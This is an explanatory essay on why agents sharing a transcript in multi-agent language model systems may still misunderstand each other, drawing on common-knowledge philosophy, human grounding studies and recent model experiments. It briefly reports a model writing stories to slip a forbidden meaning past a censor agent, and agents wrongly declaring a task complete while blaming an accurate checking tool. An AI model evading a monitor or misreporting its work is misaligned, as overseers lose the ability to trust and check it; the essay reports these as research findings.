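# Shared transcripts without shared understanding in multi-agent language model systems

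## The difference between sharing a text and sharing an understanding

A multi-agent language model system is a group of AI programs that work on the same job and coordinate by exchanging text. Software teams use these systems to sort bug reports, write code and review changes. Designers usually give the programs a record they can all read, such as a conversation, log or task board. The record shows what each program wrote but doesn't determine how each will act on it. Two programs reading the same text may still do the same task twice, undo each other's work or follow incompatible plans, even when they appear to agree throughout the record.

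Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, class such cases as miscoordination, in which agents have the same goal but still fail to cooperate. They list private information among the causes. A shared transcript seems like a natural remedy because each agent can write down what it has found for the others, but whether it works depends on what happens to the text after it is written.

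### What an agent has in front of it

A language model by itself is a function from text to text. It keeps nothing between calls, so anything that should influence its next output has to be supplied again as input. This input, called the model's context, includes instructions, earlier messages, files and tool results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent as one or more model calls wrapped with external interaction. In practice, this means a model running in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Copies are cheap, and Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the training cost of one system over millions of them. The members of a team may therefore have the same weights (the numbers that training produced) and differ only in their contexts.

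The harness is the program that builds the model's context and runs its tools. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a typical loop. The harness assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and appends the result. The harness then checks whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold, and if so compacts it, replacing it with something shorter before the next round. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "context manager" for the part of the harness that determines what information enters the context, when, and in what form.

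"The agent has the transcript" can mean either that the transcript is stored somewhere the harness can reach or that its text is in the model's input. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that separates the two. The session, an append-only log of everything that happened, is stored outside the model's context. The harness can fetch slices of it and transform them before passing them to the model.

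Agents share a record in roughly four ways. The most familiar is the group chat, where people and agents post in one thread. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes how anyone in the thread can take up the work where someone else left it. A second is the forwarded trace, where one agent's harness passes all of that agent's messages, tool calls and results to another agent instead of a summary.

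The third is a shared file or memory. In the agent teams of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each teammate has its own context, and the team works from a shared task list and messages. According to the developer site alexop.dev, teammates load the same project files but do not inherit the lead agent's conversation. Agents can also start sharing memory by accident. In an experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents were not told that their scratch store was shared, but within 20 steps they found and used each other's results.

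The last way is to copy a context by starting a second instance from the same input as the first. The two instances have identical contexts until a new message or tool result reaches only one of them.

### Five steps

Suppose a line in a shared record reads "the backup is still running". For a team to act on that line together, five things have to happen, and each can fail even if the ones before it succeed.

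1. The text is available. The line is somewhere that every agent's harness can reach. This fails if the message went to a private thread, or if a harness compacted it away and nobody had stored the original.
2. The text is opened. The line enters the agent's context. A complete log on a disk does nothing for an agent whose harness fetched only the latest fifty events.
3. The text is given weight. A context can run to hundreds of pages, and a line can sit in it without making any difference. A rough test is to delete the line and see whether the agent's next action changes.
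4. The text is connected to the agent's own task. An agent may answer correctly that a backup is running, if someone asks, and start a deployment a moment later because nothing in its instructions links deployments to backups.
5. Each agent knows that the others have done the same. Without this, an agent that has understood the line perfectly well still cannot count on the others to wait.

Saying that an agent "knows" a fact here means only that its actions and answers depend on the fact in the right way. An agent's reading of a transcript is what it takes the transcript to mean, as shown by what it would do or answer next.

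The fifth step can be missing even when text passes freely between agents. In the scratch-store experiment, a lenient automated check found signs that an agent had inferred another agent's presence in at most 140 of 381 cases across all of the agent's steps, and in 11 of 381 at the step where it read the other agent's entry.

### Everyone knowing, and common knowledge

The fifth step adds what philosophers call common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) points out that each member knowing a fact implies nothing about what any member takes the others to know.

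An example from Clark and Marshall's *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) shows why the extra levels matter. Ann and Bob read the early edition of a newspaper together and see that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Bob reads the correction and circles it. Ann later sees the correction and Bob's circle in the same copy, and realises that Bob has no way of knowing she has seen them. She then asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. Both of them know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Bob is still likely to misunderstand her question, because he has good reason to think she is going by the early edition.

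Clark and Marshall extend the story level by level and find that no finite number of levels closes every gap. Yet people manage to refer to films in a few seconds, so they cannot be checking an infinite list. The way out that Clark and Marshall favour comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* appeared in 1969. A group can rely on a basis, some public state of affairs that meets three conditions:

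- each member has reason to believe that the basis holds;
- the basis indicates to each member that the others have reason to believe it too;
- the basis indicates to each member the fact in question.

If Ann and Bob had looked at the correction together, that one event would have met all three conditions, and neither would have had to work out, level by level, what each knew about the other's knowledge.

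A shared transcript meets the first condition for such a basis if every agent opens it. To meet the second, each agent also needs grounds to suppose that the others have opened it. The third is the hardest to meet, because Lewis also assumed that the members share "rationality, inductive standards and background information", so that the basis indicates the same thing to all of them. Agents with different instructions, files and tool results lack this shared background. Two of them can have the same line in context, each with good reason to think that the other has it too, and draw different conclusions from it.

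Clark and Marshall also observe that people need stronger assumptions when they have weaker evidence that they attended to something together. Two people looking at a candle on the table between them need hardly any assumptions. If one of them has only mentioned something, each has to assume that the other was listening, understood, and can still recall it. By this measure, a log that agents open at different moments, through different harnesses, is weak evidence.

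Strict common knowledge, with its endless levels, is too much to demand, and not only because agents are finite. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, discuss the philosopher Harvey Lederman's case of two perfect reasoners looking at a mast 300 cm tall. Each can misjudge the height by a small margin, and both know this. For all the first knows, the mast looks slightly shorter to the second, who may in turn think it looks slightly shorter still to the first. After enough of these steps, the height falls below 100 cm. The two therefore lack strict common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though both can plainly see that it is. Bozdag and Roy reply that Lewis's version of common knowledge withstands this objection because it requires only reasons to believe, and one can have a good reason to believe something without ruling out every alternative.

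The modest version is the sensible standard for a team of agents. Each agent needs decent reason to expect that the others have read the line and will act on it in a compatible way. People in conversation establish this by asking and confirming as they go, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls grounding. How groups of language model agents might establish it is much less settled. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Knows Who Knows?* that most research has tested whether a single agent can infer another's belief, and far less has looked at what a group holds in common.

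### A definition of a reading

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, supply a formal definition. They wrote it for participants in a meeting, but it carries over to agents with little change. Let *u* be the transcript and let ι (iota) be an issue that the participants have to settle, such as whether to release today. The reading of participant *i* on that issue is

$$c_i(\iota) = C(\iota;\, r_i,\, g_i,\, a_i,\, u)$$

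where $r_i$ is the participant's role, $g_i$ the goals that the participant pursues without stating them, and $a_i$ the tacit assumptions, meaning premises that seem too settled to mention. The value $c_i(\iota)$ is the commitment that the participant would make on the issue. The role is usually visible to the others; the goals and assumptions are private. The divergences are then the issues on which at least two readings differ:

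$$M = \{\iota \in I : c_i(\iota) \neq c_j(\iota) \text{ for some } i \neq j\}$$

with *I* the set of all issues at stake. When the transcript ends in apparent agreement, the members of *M* are silent divergences. In the example that Liu and colleagues give, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old codebase written in Lua-Torch, while the engineer goes off and studies the modern PyTorch.

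Every participant reads the same *u*, so the differences between their readings come from the other terms, and studying *u* more closely is a poor way to find *M*. It works better to ask each participant the same question separately and compare the answers, as Liu and colleagues do with multiple-choice questions.

Two adjustments make the definition fit agents better. After compaction or a partial fetch, agents may have different versions of the transcript, so *u* becomes $u_i$ and the failure lies in the first two steps. A model's output also usually involves random sampling, so an agent's reading is better understood as what it would do most of the time. The definition also doesn't cover the fifth step. Every agent may read the transcript the same way, leaving *M* empty, without any of them being in a position to rely on that.

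### One thread, three readings

In an invented example, a release team has a human manager, a human developer and three agents. The agents are instances of the same model, and each has the entire thread in its context. The release agent's instructions are to get new versions live promptly, the database agent's are to protect customer data, and the test agent's are to make sure that nothing goes out untested. One morning's thread has ten lines.

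1. At 10:02 the manager announces that version 4.2 goes live today.
2. At 10:05 the test agent reports that build 311 has passed the full test suite.
3. At 10:11 the database agent reports that 4.2 needs a new column in the customer table, which it will add after a backup.
4. At 10:30 the developer adds a small fix to the login page, which produces build 312.
5. At 10:38 an automatic message from the build server lists all checks on build 312 as green.
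6. At 10:40 the manager writes that this looks good and that the team should go ahead when ready.
7. At 10:41 the release agent acknowledges.
8. At 10:44 the database agent reports that the backup is running and will take about an hour.
9. At 10:45 the test agent acknowledges.
10. At 10:47 the manager thanks everyone and leaves the thread.

A minute later the release agent puts build 312 live, and the test agent starts the full forty-minute test suite on it. The database agent waits for its backup to finish before it changes the customer table. The new version queries a column that does not exist yet, so customers cannot log in.

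The release agent gave the most weight to line 6, the go-ahead, and counted the green checks in line 5 as "ready". The database agent relied most on its own message, line 8, and took "ready" to mean that the backup was complete and the column in place. It had some grounds for expecting the others to wait, because it had announced the delay, one agent had acknowledged it and nobody had objected. The test agent focused on line 4, a code change made after its last test run. It assumed that the "checks" in line 5 were the quick ones, but the build server had already run the full suite.

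None of this was a failure of access. Each agent could have repeated any of the ten lines correctly. Their answers to four questions at 10:48 would have been these:

| Issue | Release agent | Database agent | Test agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does version 4.2 go live today? | yes | yes | yes |
| Has build 312 passed the full suite? | yes | yes | no |
| Does the release have to wait for the backup? | no | yes | no |
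| Can build 312 go live now? | yes | no | no |

The first issue is outside *M* and the other three are in it. On the last issue, the database agent and the test agent agree, but for unrelated reasons. If the release agent had held back, they would have stopped agreeing at 11:28, when the tests passed while the backup was still running. Someone who had asked only about the last issue would have counted the two agents as aligned.

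The three outcomes that recur in research on agent teams all occur that morning. The first is silent divergence, since by 10:47 the agents read the thread differently and nothing in it shows that they do. The second is duplicated work, when the tests are run again. The third is conflicting actions, namely the deployment and the postponed table change. Each was reasonable given how its agent read the thread, but the two were harmful together.

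Silent divergence may do no harm if the issue never comes up. Agents can also duplicate work without disagreeing about the facts. If line 5 had been missing, two agents might both have correctly concluded that build 312 needed testing, and both started the suite. They would agree that somebody should test the build, but each would expect to do it itself.

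## Human overhearers, and language models given the same matching task

Nobody in the release thread asked a question, and asking is a large part of how people ground what they say. The psychologist Herbert Clark and several colleagues developed an account of this process, mostly in the 1980s. Their account implies that a person who hears a whole conversation but cannot take part should understand less than the people talking, even though all of them have the same words. This implication bears directly on agents that share a record.

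### How a remark becomes common ground

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes reference as joint work, rather than a speaker picking a phrase and a listener decoding it. The speaker offers a noun phrase, and the two of them repair, expand or replace it until both accept a version. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) applies the idea to conversation in general, using a unit called the contribution, which has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker puts forward an utterance for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of understanding until both believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The utterance joins their common ground, meaning what they take each other to know and accept, only after they reach that point.

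*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives an example in which the two phases occur separately. Alan stumbles while asking Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the last few words with him, he confirms them, and she answers no. Alan had presented his question before she checked, but her "no" was the first positive evidence that she had understood it.

Clark and Schaefer order such evidence roughly from weak to strong. The partner may keep paying attention, begin a relevant next turn, nod or say "uh huh", show understanding by acting on the remark or paraphrasing it, or repeat it word for word. People seek only as much evidence as the occasion requires, so they read a phone number back digit by digit but let small talk pass with a nod. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by proposing that partners try to keep their combined effort low. Offering a rough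 description and waiting for the partner's reaction usually takes the two less effort than composing a perfect description, but it works only if the reaction can reach the speaker.

On this scale, the acknowledgements in the release thread were middling evidence. When the release agent acknowledged the manager's go-ahead, it showed that it had received the message but not how it had interpreted "when ready". If it had replied that it would put build 312 live at 10:48, the database agent could have objected to that plan.

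### The listener who cannot answer

Clark's group tested the account with a matching task. Two people sit on either side of a screen, each with the same set of tangrams, which are silhouettes made of simple geometric shapes. The figures look vaguely like people or animals and have no agreed names. One person, the director, describes the figures one by one in a target order, and the other, the matcher, tries to arrange theirs the same way. They repeat the task with the same figures in new orders. In the first round, one pair in the 1986 study used 54 words over six turns for a single figure, settling on someone climbing stairs with a diamond sticking out behind. By the sixth round they used four words for it, including "stair climber" and the matcher's "okay".

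Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, added an overhearer, who had the same figures and task as the matcher and heard every word, but could not speak to the matcher or the director. If understanding only required decoding words against general knowledge, overhearers should have done as well as matchers. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, matchers placed the figures almost perfectly. Overhearers who listened from the start got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who heard the recordings only from the third round on got between 68% and 73%.

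The late overhearers understandably had trouble, since they had missed the rounds in which the pair invented its labels. The other overhearers heard every round but still made errors, possibly because of the pace. Catchpole (2006), in *Interaction in dialogue*, a doctoral thesis on feedback in conversation, points out that a pair moves on as soon as the addressee has chosen a figure, whether or not the overhearer has finished with it. But Schober and Clark also let some overhearers stop and start the tape as they liked, and the extra time did not seem to help.

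A more likely reason is that the director stops describing a figure when one particular person has understood. A small calculation, which is not Schober and Clark's, shows how much difference that can make. Suppose that any description of a figure fails to get through to a listener with probability *q*, independently for each listener and each description. The director keeps trying new descriptions until the addressee understands, so the addressee ends up at 100%. The overhearer hears the same *n* descriptions and fails only if all of them fail. Summing over the possible values of *n* gives

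$$P(\text{overhearer is right}) = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-q)\,q^{n-1}\,q^{n} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

With *q* at one quarter, the overhearer is right 80% of the time. The two listeners are equally able and have heard the same words, but the conversation was adapted to only one of them. The result depends on the listeners finding different descriptions obscure. If every description were either clear to both or obscure to both, the overhearer would also reach 100%.

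Fox Tree (1999) found that overhearers identified tangrams more accurately from a dialogue than from a monologue, even though a speaker with a silent audience has to be clear without help from questions. Catchpole replicated the finding and lists several possible reasons. An addressee may offer a second way of seeing the figure, such as an ice skater where the director saw a chicken, or may ask a question that makes the director clear up a vague point. If this holds for agents, a thread in which two of them question each other should be more useful to a third than a finished report.

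### Equal information, unequal standing

*Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* measured what listeners understood. A speaker also has to judge what a listener can be expected to know, and that judgement depends on more than what the listener has heard. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) describes the roles that Clark distinguished. Side participants belong to a conversation but are not currently being addressed. Overhearers have no rights or responsibilities in it. They are bystanders if the speakers know they are there, and eavesdroppers if they listen secretly or later.

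In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), directors did six rounds of the matching task with one matcher and then six more with a second. During the first six rounds, the second matcher had one of four roles. Side participants sat at the director's table. Omniscient bystanders saw the director's figures and heard the conversation over a video link, and the director knew this. Simple bystanders sat in the same room and heard everything but could not see the figures. Naive partners were elsewhere, doing something unrelated.

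| Second matcher's earlier position | Director's words per figure, last round with first matcher | Director's words per figure, first round with second matcher | Time for that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side participant | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 s |
| Omniscient bystander | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 s |
| Simple bystander | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 s |
| Naive partner | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 s |

The side participants and the omniscient bystanders had seen and heard the same things, yet the round took almost twice as long with the bystanders. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that this is because a director cannot be sure a person watching from another room is paying attention and keeping up. The study was small, with eight groups in each condition, and the video condition ran at a different university from the rest. The times also reflect both the director's caution and the matcher's understanding, so they don't isolate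 either one.

The simple bystanders most closely resemble an agent that can read a team's messages but not the files those messages refer to. After listening to six rounds of conversation, they took about as long on the next round as people who had heard none of it.

### Addressees who start from their own view

Clark's account may overestimate how well participants use common ground. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated an addressee at a set of open shelves, with some compartments hidden from the director on the other side. The director might ask for the small candle, meaning the smaller of the two that both people could see, when an even smaller one stood in a hidden compartment. Addressees often looked at the hidden candle first, and sometimes reached for it, although they knew the director could not see it. Keysar and colleagues concluded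 that people begin with an egocentric reading, based on what they can see, and then use common ground to correct it. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Common Ground* describes a similar dispute about whether speakers tailor their words to a listener or only appear to, while relying on rough guesses.

The main reply is that the hidden candle was the smallest, so it fitted the director's words better than the intended one did. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) used hidden and shared objects that fitted the words equally well. Their listeners favoured the shared object from the earliest moments, though they still sometimes glanced at the hidden one. Galati and Brennan (2010) conclude that speakers shorten what they repeat at least partly because of the listener. They add that a speaker can do this with a single bit of information, namely whether this listener has heard it before.

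People therefore use common ground early, but their own perspective continues to interfere. This is a bigger problem for overhearers, because an addressee who reaches for the wrong candle finds out at once, while someone reading the exchange later can keep the wrong interpretation indefinitely.

### Models reading a transcript

Wang and colleagues tested language models as overhearers. They used 80 conversations from 2001, in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets over repeated rounds. Nobody had published the transcripts, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Each model received the transcript of a round and an image of 13 numbered pictures, and had to list the ten targets in order.

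The human matchers got every card right. The three large commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, averaged between 46% and 77%, depending on the round and the pictures. The open-weight models ranged from 4% to 43%. Guessing would give about 8%. Unlike human overhearers, none of the seven models improved consistently as it read more rounds from the same pair.

These models were released by early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with pictures. The follow-up tests are more informative because they vary how much text the model receives at once. When GPT-4o received one object's description at a time, its accuracy rose by 16 points on the dogs, but the gain on the baskets was small and could have been chance. When it received all four rounds at once and could reread any of them, its accuracy fell by 14 to 26 points on every round after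 the first, though some of that loss may come from having to solve four rounds in one answer.

The study cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from overhearing, because Wang and colleagues did not test human overhearers on these transcripts or let the models act as the matcher and ask questions.

### Models that can answer back

In *PARLEY*, published in November, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of agents four cooperative puzzles adapted from psychology experiments, including a tangram task. Both agents were instances of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The agents wrote to each other in a shared text channel and requested screenshots to see the puzzle. There were 100 conversations per puzzle, each ending when the agents solved the puzzle or reached 30 turns.

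| Puzzle | What the two agents could see and do | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tangrams | One saw the target sequence of four figures; the other could place and submit figures | 34% |
| Map | One saw the map and its obstacles; the other could move | 55% |
| Grid | Both saw the same grid; one could place only crosses, the other only circles | 73% |
| Scene | Each saw the same scene with different objects missing | 80% |

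In related experiments, people solve tangram tasks 78% to 96% of the time, although the formats differ too much for an exact comparison. Of the conversations still running at turn 12, 37% eventually succeeded, compared with 19% of those still running at turn 20. Harder puzzles take longer, but Hernandez and Wilson also think that misunderstandings tended to build up when the early turns failed to resolve them.

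They had GPT-4o list the problems in every conversation, successful or not, and a clustering program sorted the 1,621 listed problems into six groups. The largest group, verification (34.7%), covered agents that did not check their progress, announced too early that they had finished, or lost track of the state of the puzzle. Grounding (17.4%) covered vague, wordy or redundant messages that failed to establish a shared understanding.

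These percentages show how often each problem occurred, which doesn't establish how much it affected the outcome. Verification problems occurred in 89% of the successful conversations and 70% of the failed ones, perhaps because successful pairs checked more and so had more chances to make mistakes. Once Hernandez and Wilson controlled for the puzzle and the other problems, verification problems were associated with failure. The clearest warning sign was an agent ignoring feedback, which occurred in 78.5% of the failed conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. In the tangram task, for example, one agent submitted a sequence, learned that two figures were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the first one again.

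In one grid puzzle, a checking tool reported one remaining difference between the agents' grid and the target. Both agents had the same grid, messages and tool result, and both declared that the grid matched the target perfectly and blamed the discrepancy on an error in the tool. They had grounded the claim by Clark and Schaefer's standard, since one presented it and the other accepted it, but it was false. Grounding can establish that two parties understand each other without ensuring that they are right.

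According to Hernandez and Wilson, people cling to their own view, while these agents sometimes gave up a correct position as soon as their partner disagreed. If so, an agent's acceptance is weaker evidence of shared understanding than a person's, because it may follow whatever the partner said last. When a prompt told both agents to confirm shared understanding, ask specific questions and trust tool results over intuition, the overall success rate rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. The tangram rate rose from 34% to 46%, but that change on its own could be due to chance.

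Newer models also have trouble when they aren't missing information. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used a building task in which three directors instruct one builder. Normally each director sees only one side of the target structure, but in one condition every agent could see all three views. In that condition, teams of GPT-5.4-mini agents completed 46% of the structure on average within 20 turns, while a single builder with the same views and no directors reached 93%. The single builder also had a list of useful legal moves at every step, so the comparison overstates how much having to communicate hurt the team's performance.

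### Messages that assume too much

The simplest explanation for weak grounding is that models seldom attempt it. Shaikh and colleagues counted grounding acts, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, in model output for *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024). They found fewer than in human dialogue, and text that presumed common ground instead of building it. Prompting for these acts made them more frequent but hardly brought the models closer to human behaviour. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* points to a possible cause in training. A model that learns from transcripts of other people's conversations is an overhearer, which limits what it can learn about when to ask for clarification.

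In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (October 2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues examined the messages agents send back after working alone. They tested whether the requester could understand each reply from what they had already seen, and whether it answered the request, rather than counting grounding acts. Of 480 replies from eight current models, 54% failed. The failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the failed replies mentioned something the requester had never seen or used a label the agent had coined while working. One cited "R07", the agent's own index number for a paper. Replies after three or more rounds of tool use failed 70% of the time.

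After coining the label "stair climber", the directors spelled things out again for a stranger. An agent that coins a label and then uses it with a newcomer leaves out that explanation. Telling the models about their reader did not help, but specifying what the reply had to contain cut the failure rate from 52% to 43%, and having a second model rewrite the reply cut it to 36%.

### An agent with only the log

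An agent that reads a log after the fact is an eavesdropper in Clark's scheme, although it is usually allowed to read the log. Several of the human overhearer's handicaps should apply to it because they don't depend on human psychology. The agents in the log stopped explaining once they were satisfied that they understood each other, even if a later reader would need more. If the harness has fetched only recent messages or compacted the early ones, the reader is a late overhearer who never saw the labels being introduced. And if it misreads something, the other agents can't see the mistake to correct it. An agent that can post questions in the thread avoids many of these problems, provided that it notices when it needs to ask.

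Other handicaps of overhearing should shrink or vanish for an agent with the log in its context. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, a study with 60 participants, overhearers recalled less of a conversation than the people in it and were worse at remembering who had said what. The agent has the exact words and names and can reread them. Clark and Brennan call this property reviewability and list it among the differences between written media and speech. Rereading the log prevents errors of memory, but it can't supply an explanation that nobody wrote down, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model may make poor use of a long transcript even when all of it is in context.

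The effect of shared weights is harder to judge. In the calculation above, the overhearer falls behind because descriptions that work for the addressee may not work for someone else. Two instances of one model might find the same descriptions clear, which would close the gap. PARLEY gives some reason to doubt this, since its director and matcher had the same weights and still solved only a third of the tangram puzzles. But both took part in the conversation, so the result is weak evidence about a copy that only reads it.

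A fairly easy experiment would settle more of this. A third instance would receive the matcher's figures and a finished PARLEY tangram conversation, with the submitted sequences and the feedback on them removed, and would have to work out the target. The matcher would then answer from the same edited transcript in a fresh context, to show how much the removed feedback had contributed. If the third instance did no worse than the original matcher, the human result would not carry over to copies, at least for that model. If both the third instance and the fresh-context matcher did worse on puzzles that the original matcher had solved, the original matcher's advantage would come from being able to ask questions and try things out, and sharing weights would not replace that.

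## How model instances read one text differently

A simpler comparison leaves out conversation between instances. A researcher gives several instances the same text and question, doesn't show them each other's answers, and compares what they write. Copies of one model mostly agree under these conditions, but their answers can still differ because of chance or the rest of each instance's context. If the instances run different models, differences in weights can also change their answers.

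### The reasoning before the answer

Most current models write out some reasoning before they answer. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the program running it draws one at random. That word becomes part of the input for the next step. Two instances that start with identical contexts therefore have slightly different ones once they draw different words, and may have very different ones after a page of reasoning.

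Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They used three kinds of question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, a model reasoned five separate times without having to give a number. They then sampled several probability estimates from each of the five pieces of reasoning.

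Estimates that followed the same piece of reasoning were closer together than estimates that followed different reasoning about the same case. The measure is the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to which piece of reasoning came first, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among estimates that followed the same piece. It was typically about 0.5 for the two models in this test, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. It follows that the squared gap between two estimates is on average half as large when they share their reasoning as when they share only the question. The ICC is a share of whatever variation there is, so it doesn't show whether the gaps are large.

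A second test suggests that the instances remain fairly similar. Each instance reported probabilities and made decisions that depended on them, such as whether to vote a player out of the game. Smolin and Wilder predicted the decisions from the reports, and the reports from the decisions. Their predictions were most accurate when the report and the decision followed the same reasoning. But a report or decision from an instance that had reasoned separately about the same case usually had some predictive value too.

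When a team's harness copies a context after the model has reasoned, the new instances inherit that reasoning. Instances copied earlier each reason in their own way, and if the shared record contains only messages, they never see the reasoning behind one another's messages.

### Roles and background

Members of a team seldom have identical instructions. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), Ahuja, Li and Lampinen tested how instructions change a model's reading of a story. They generated allegories of 27 historical events, without naming the events or anyone involved, and asked models to interpret the allegories as a literary critic, a "deep reader" or a historian. GPT-5 identified the event 45% of the time as a deep reader and 93% of the time as a historian. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 26% and 63%.

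A large gap is unsurprising because only the historian's prompt asked for historical connections. But the story's text was the same, and the deep reader was capable of finding the event in it. A much smaller hint also helped. When the prompt gave the author a name that suited the event, such as an Indian name for an event in Indian history, GPT-5's success as a deep reader rose from 45% to 57%.

A role seems to matter less when the task already specifies what to look for. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had models answer yes-or-no questions about political texts, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. They tried 64 versions of each prompt, with and without a role, a definition, classification rules and three other components. Assigning a role raised agreement with human coders by about one percentage point,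 and adding classification rules raised it by about three.

Stronger models are also less affected by wording that makes no difference to the decision. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for the two possible errors, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was presented as a bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model examined closely, showed hardly any such effect.

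What an instance has already read can also affect how it interprets a text. In another of Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, an author agent wrote stories meant to get a forbidden meaning past a censor. Two instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro read each story, one as the censor and one as a critic. The censor had a profile of the author and a file of its own earlier verdicts, while the critic had all the author's earlier stories but no profile. The two agreed 86% of the time about a control author that wrote only on an approved topic, and 63% of the time when GPT-5 was the author. GPT-5 was trying to make them disagree, so the 63% indicates how far a deliberate attempt can lower agreement, and the 86% is closer to the rate without one.

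### Where a line falls in the context

A line's place in a long context can affect whether a model uses it. Nelson Liu and others reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models often missed information in the middle of their input. This effect has nearly disappeared in large models when the task is to look up a fact. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put one useful document among 20 and tested it in five positions. In English, the gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst positions was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model they tested.

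Position still makes a large difference when the buried item is the task itself and the text around it looks similar. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem either at the end of a context or in the middle, among other mathematics problems. Contexts ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. When the surrounding problems came with worked solutions, accuracy in the middle was lower by these amounts:

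| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 12 points | 24 points | 88 points |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a later release | 8 points | 16 points | 32 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 points | 2 points | 4 points |

Each condition had only 50 problems, so the small differences mean little. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four of the newest models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost between 16 and 56 points of accuracy on problems in the middle. The models were probably answering the wrong problem. Among the first five models tested, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the correct answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% at the end. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within four points of their normal accuracy.

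A long thread full of requests to different agents looks a lot like Zhang and colleagues' contexts. The same request may also appear at different positions in the agents' contexts. A manager's go-ahead could be the last line in one agent's context but come before forty pages of test output in another's.

Where a note appears in the text affects a model's answer more than whether it is in the system message or the user's message. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes adding a false hint to multiple-choice questions that a model otherwise always got right. A note that only stated the wrong answer led to an error rate of 10.9% in the system message, where a developer puts standing instructions, and 21.7% at the end, after the answer options. A note that also argued for the wrong answer caused the most errors when it came before the question. Moving either note from the system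 message to the top of the user's message, which leaves it in the same place in the text, changed the error rate by only three to six percentage points.

### Summaries that keep different things

After a harness compacts their histories, agents may no longer have the same text. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the agent will need for the rest of the session. Two agents with different tasks should make different predictions from the same thread, and will often make them at different times.

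Compression can remove much of the information in a text. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length, and asked about 20 of them at random. The model answered 40% correctly and reported that it no longer had the rest, rather than inventing answers. Most threads need much less compression than that, but an agent at work may not be asked about a missing fact, and so may never detect that it is missing.

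Compaction can also remove instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Suppose two agents on a team each lose one of the three rules at random. For any given rule, the chance that both agents still have it is 4/9, the chance that exactly one does is also 4/9, and the chance that neither does is 1/9. Copies that summarise similar histories would probably lose the same rules more often than this, which would make them more alike without making them safer.

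A summary can also keep a fact but reduce its influence on what an agent does. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared agents stopped at the same decision point and given either the full history or a summary of it. Agents given the summary were worse at recognising that they had finished the task. The summary also changed what they did at earlier points.

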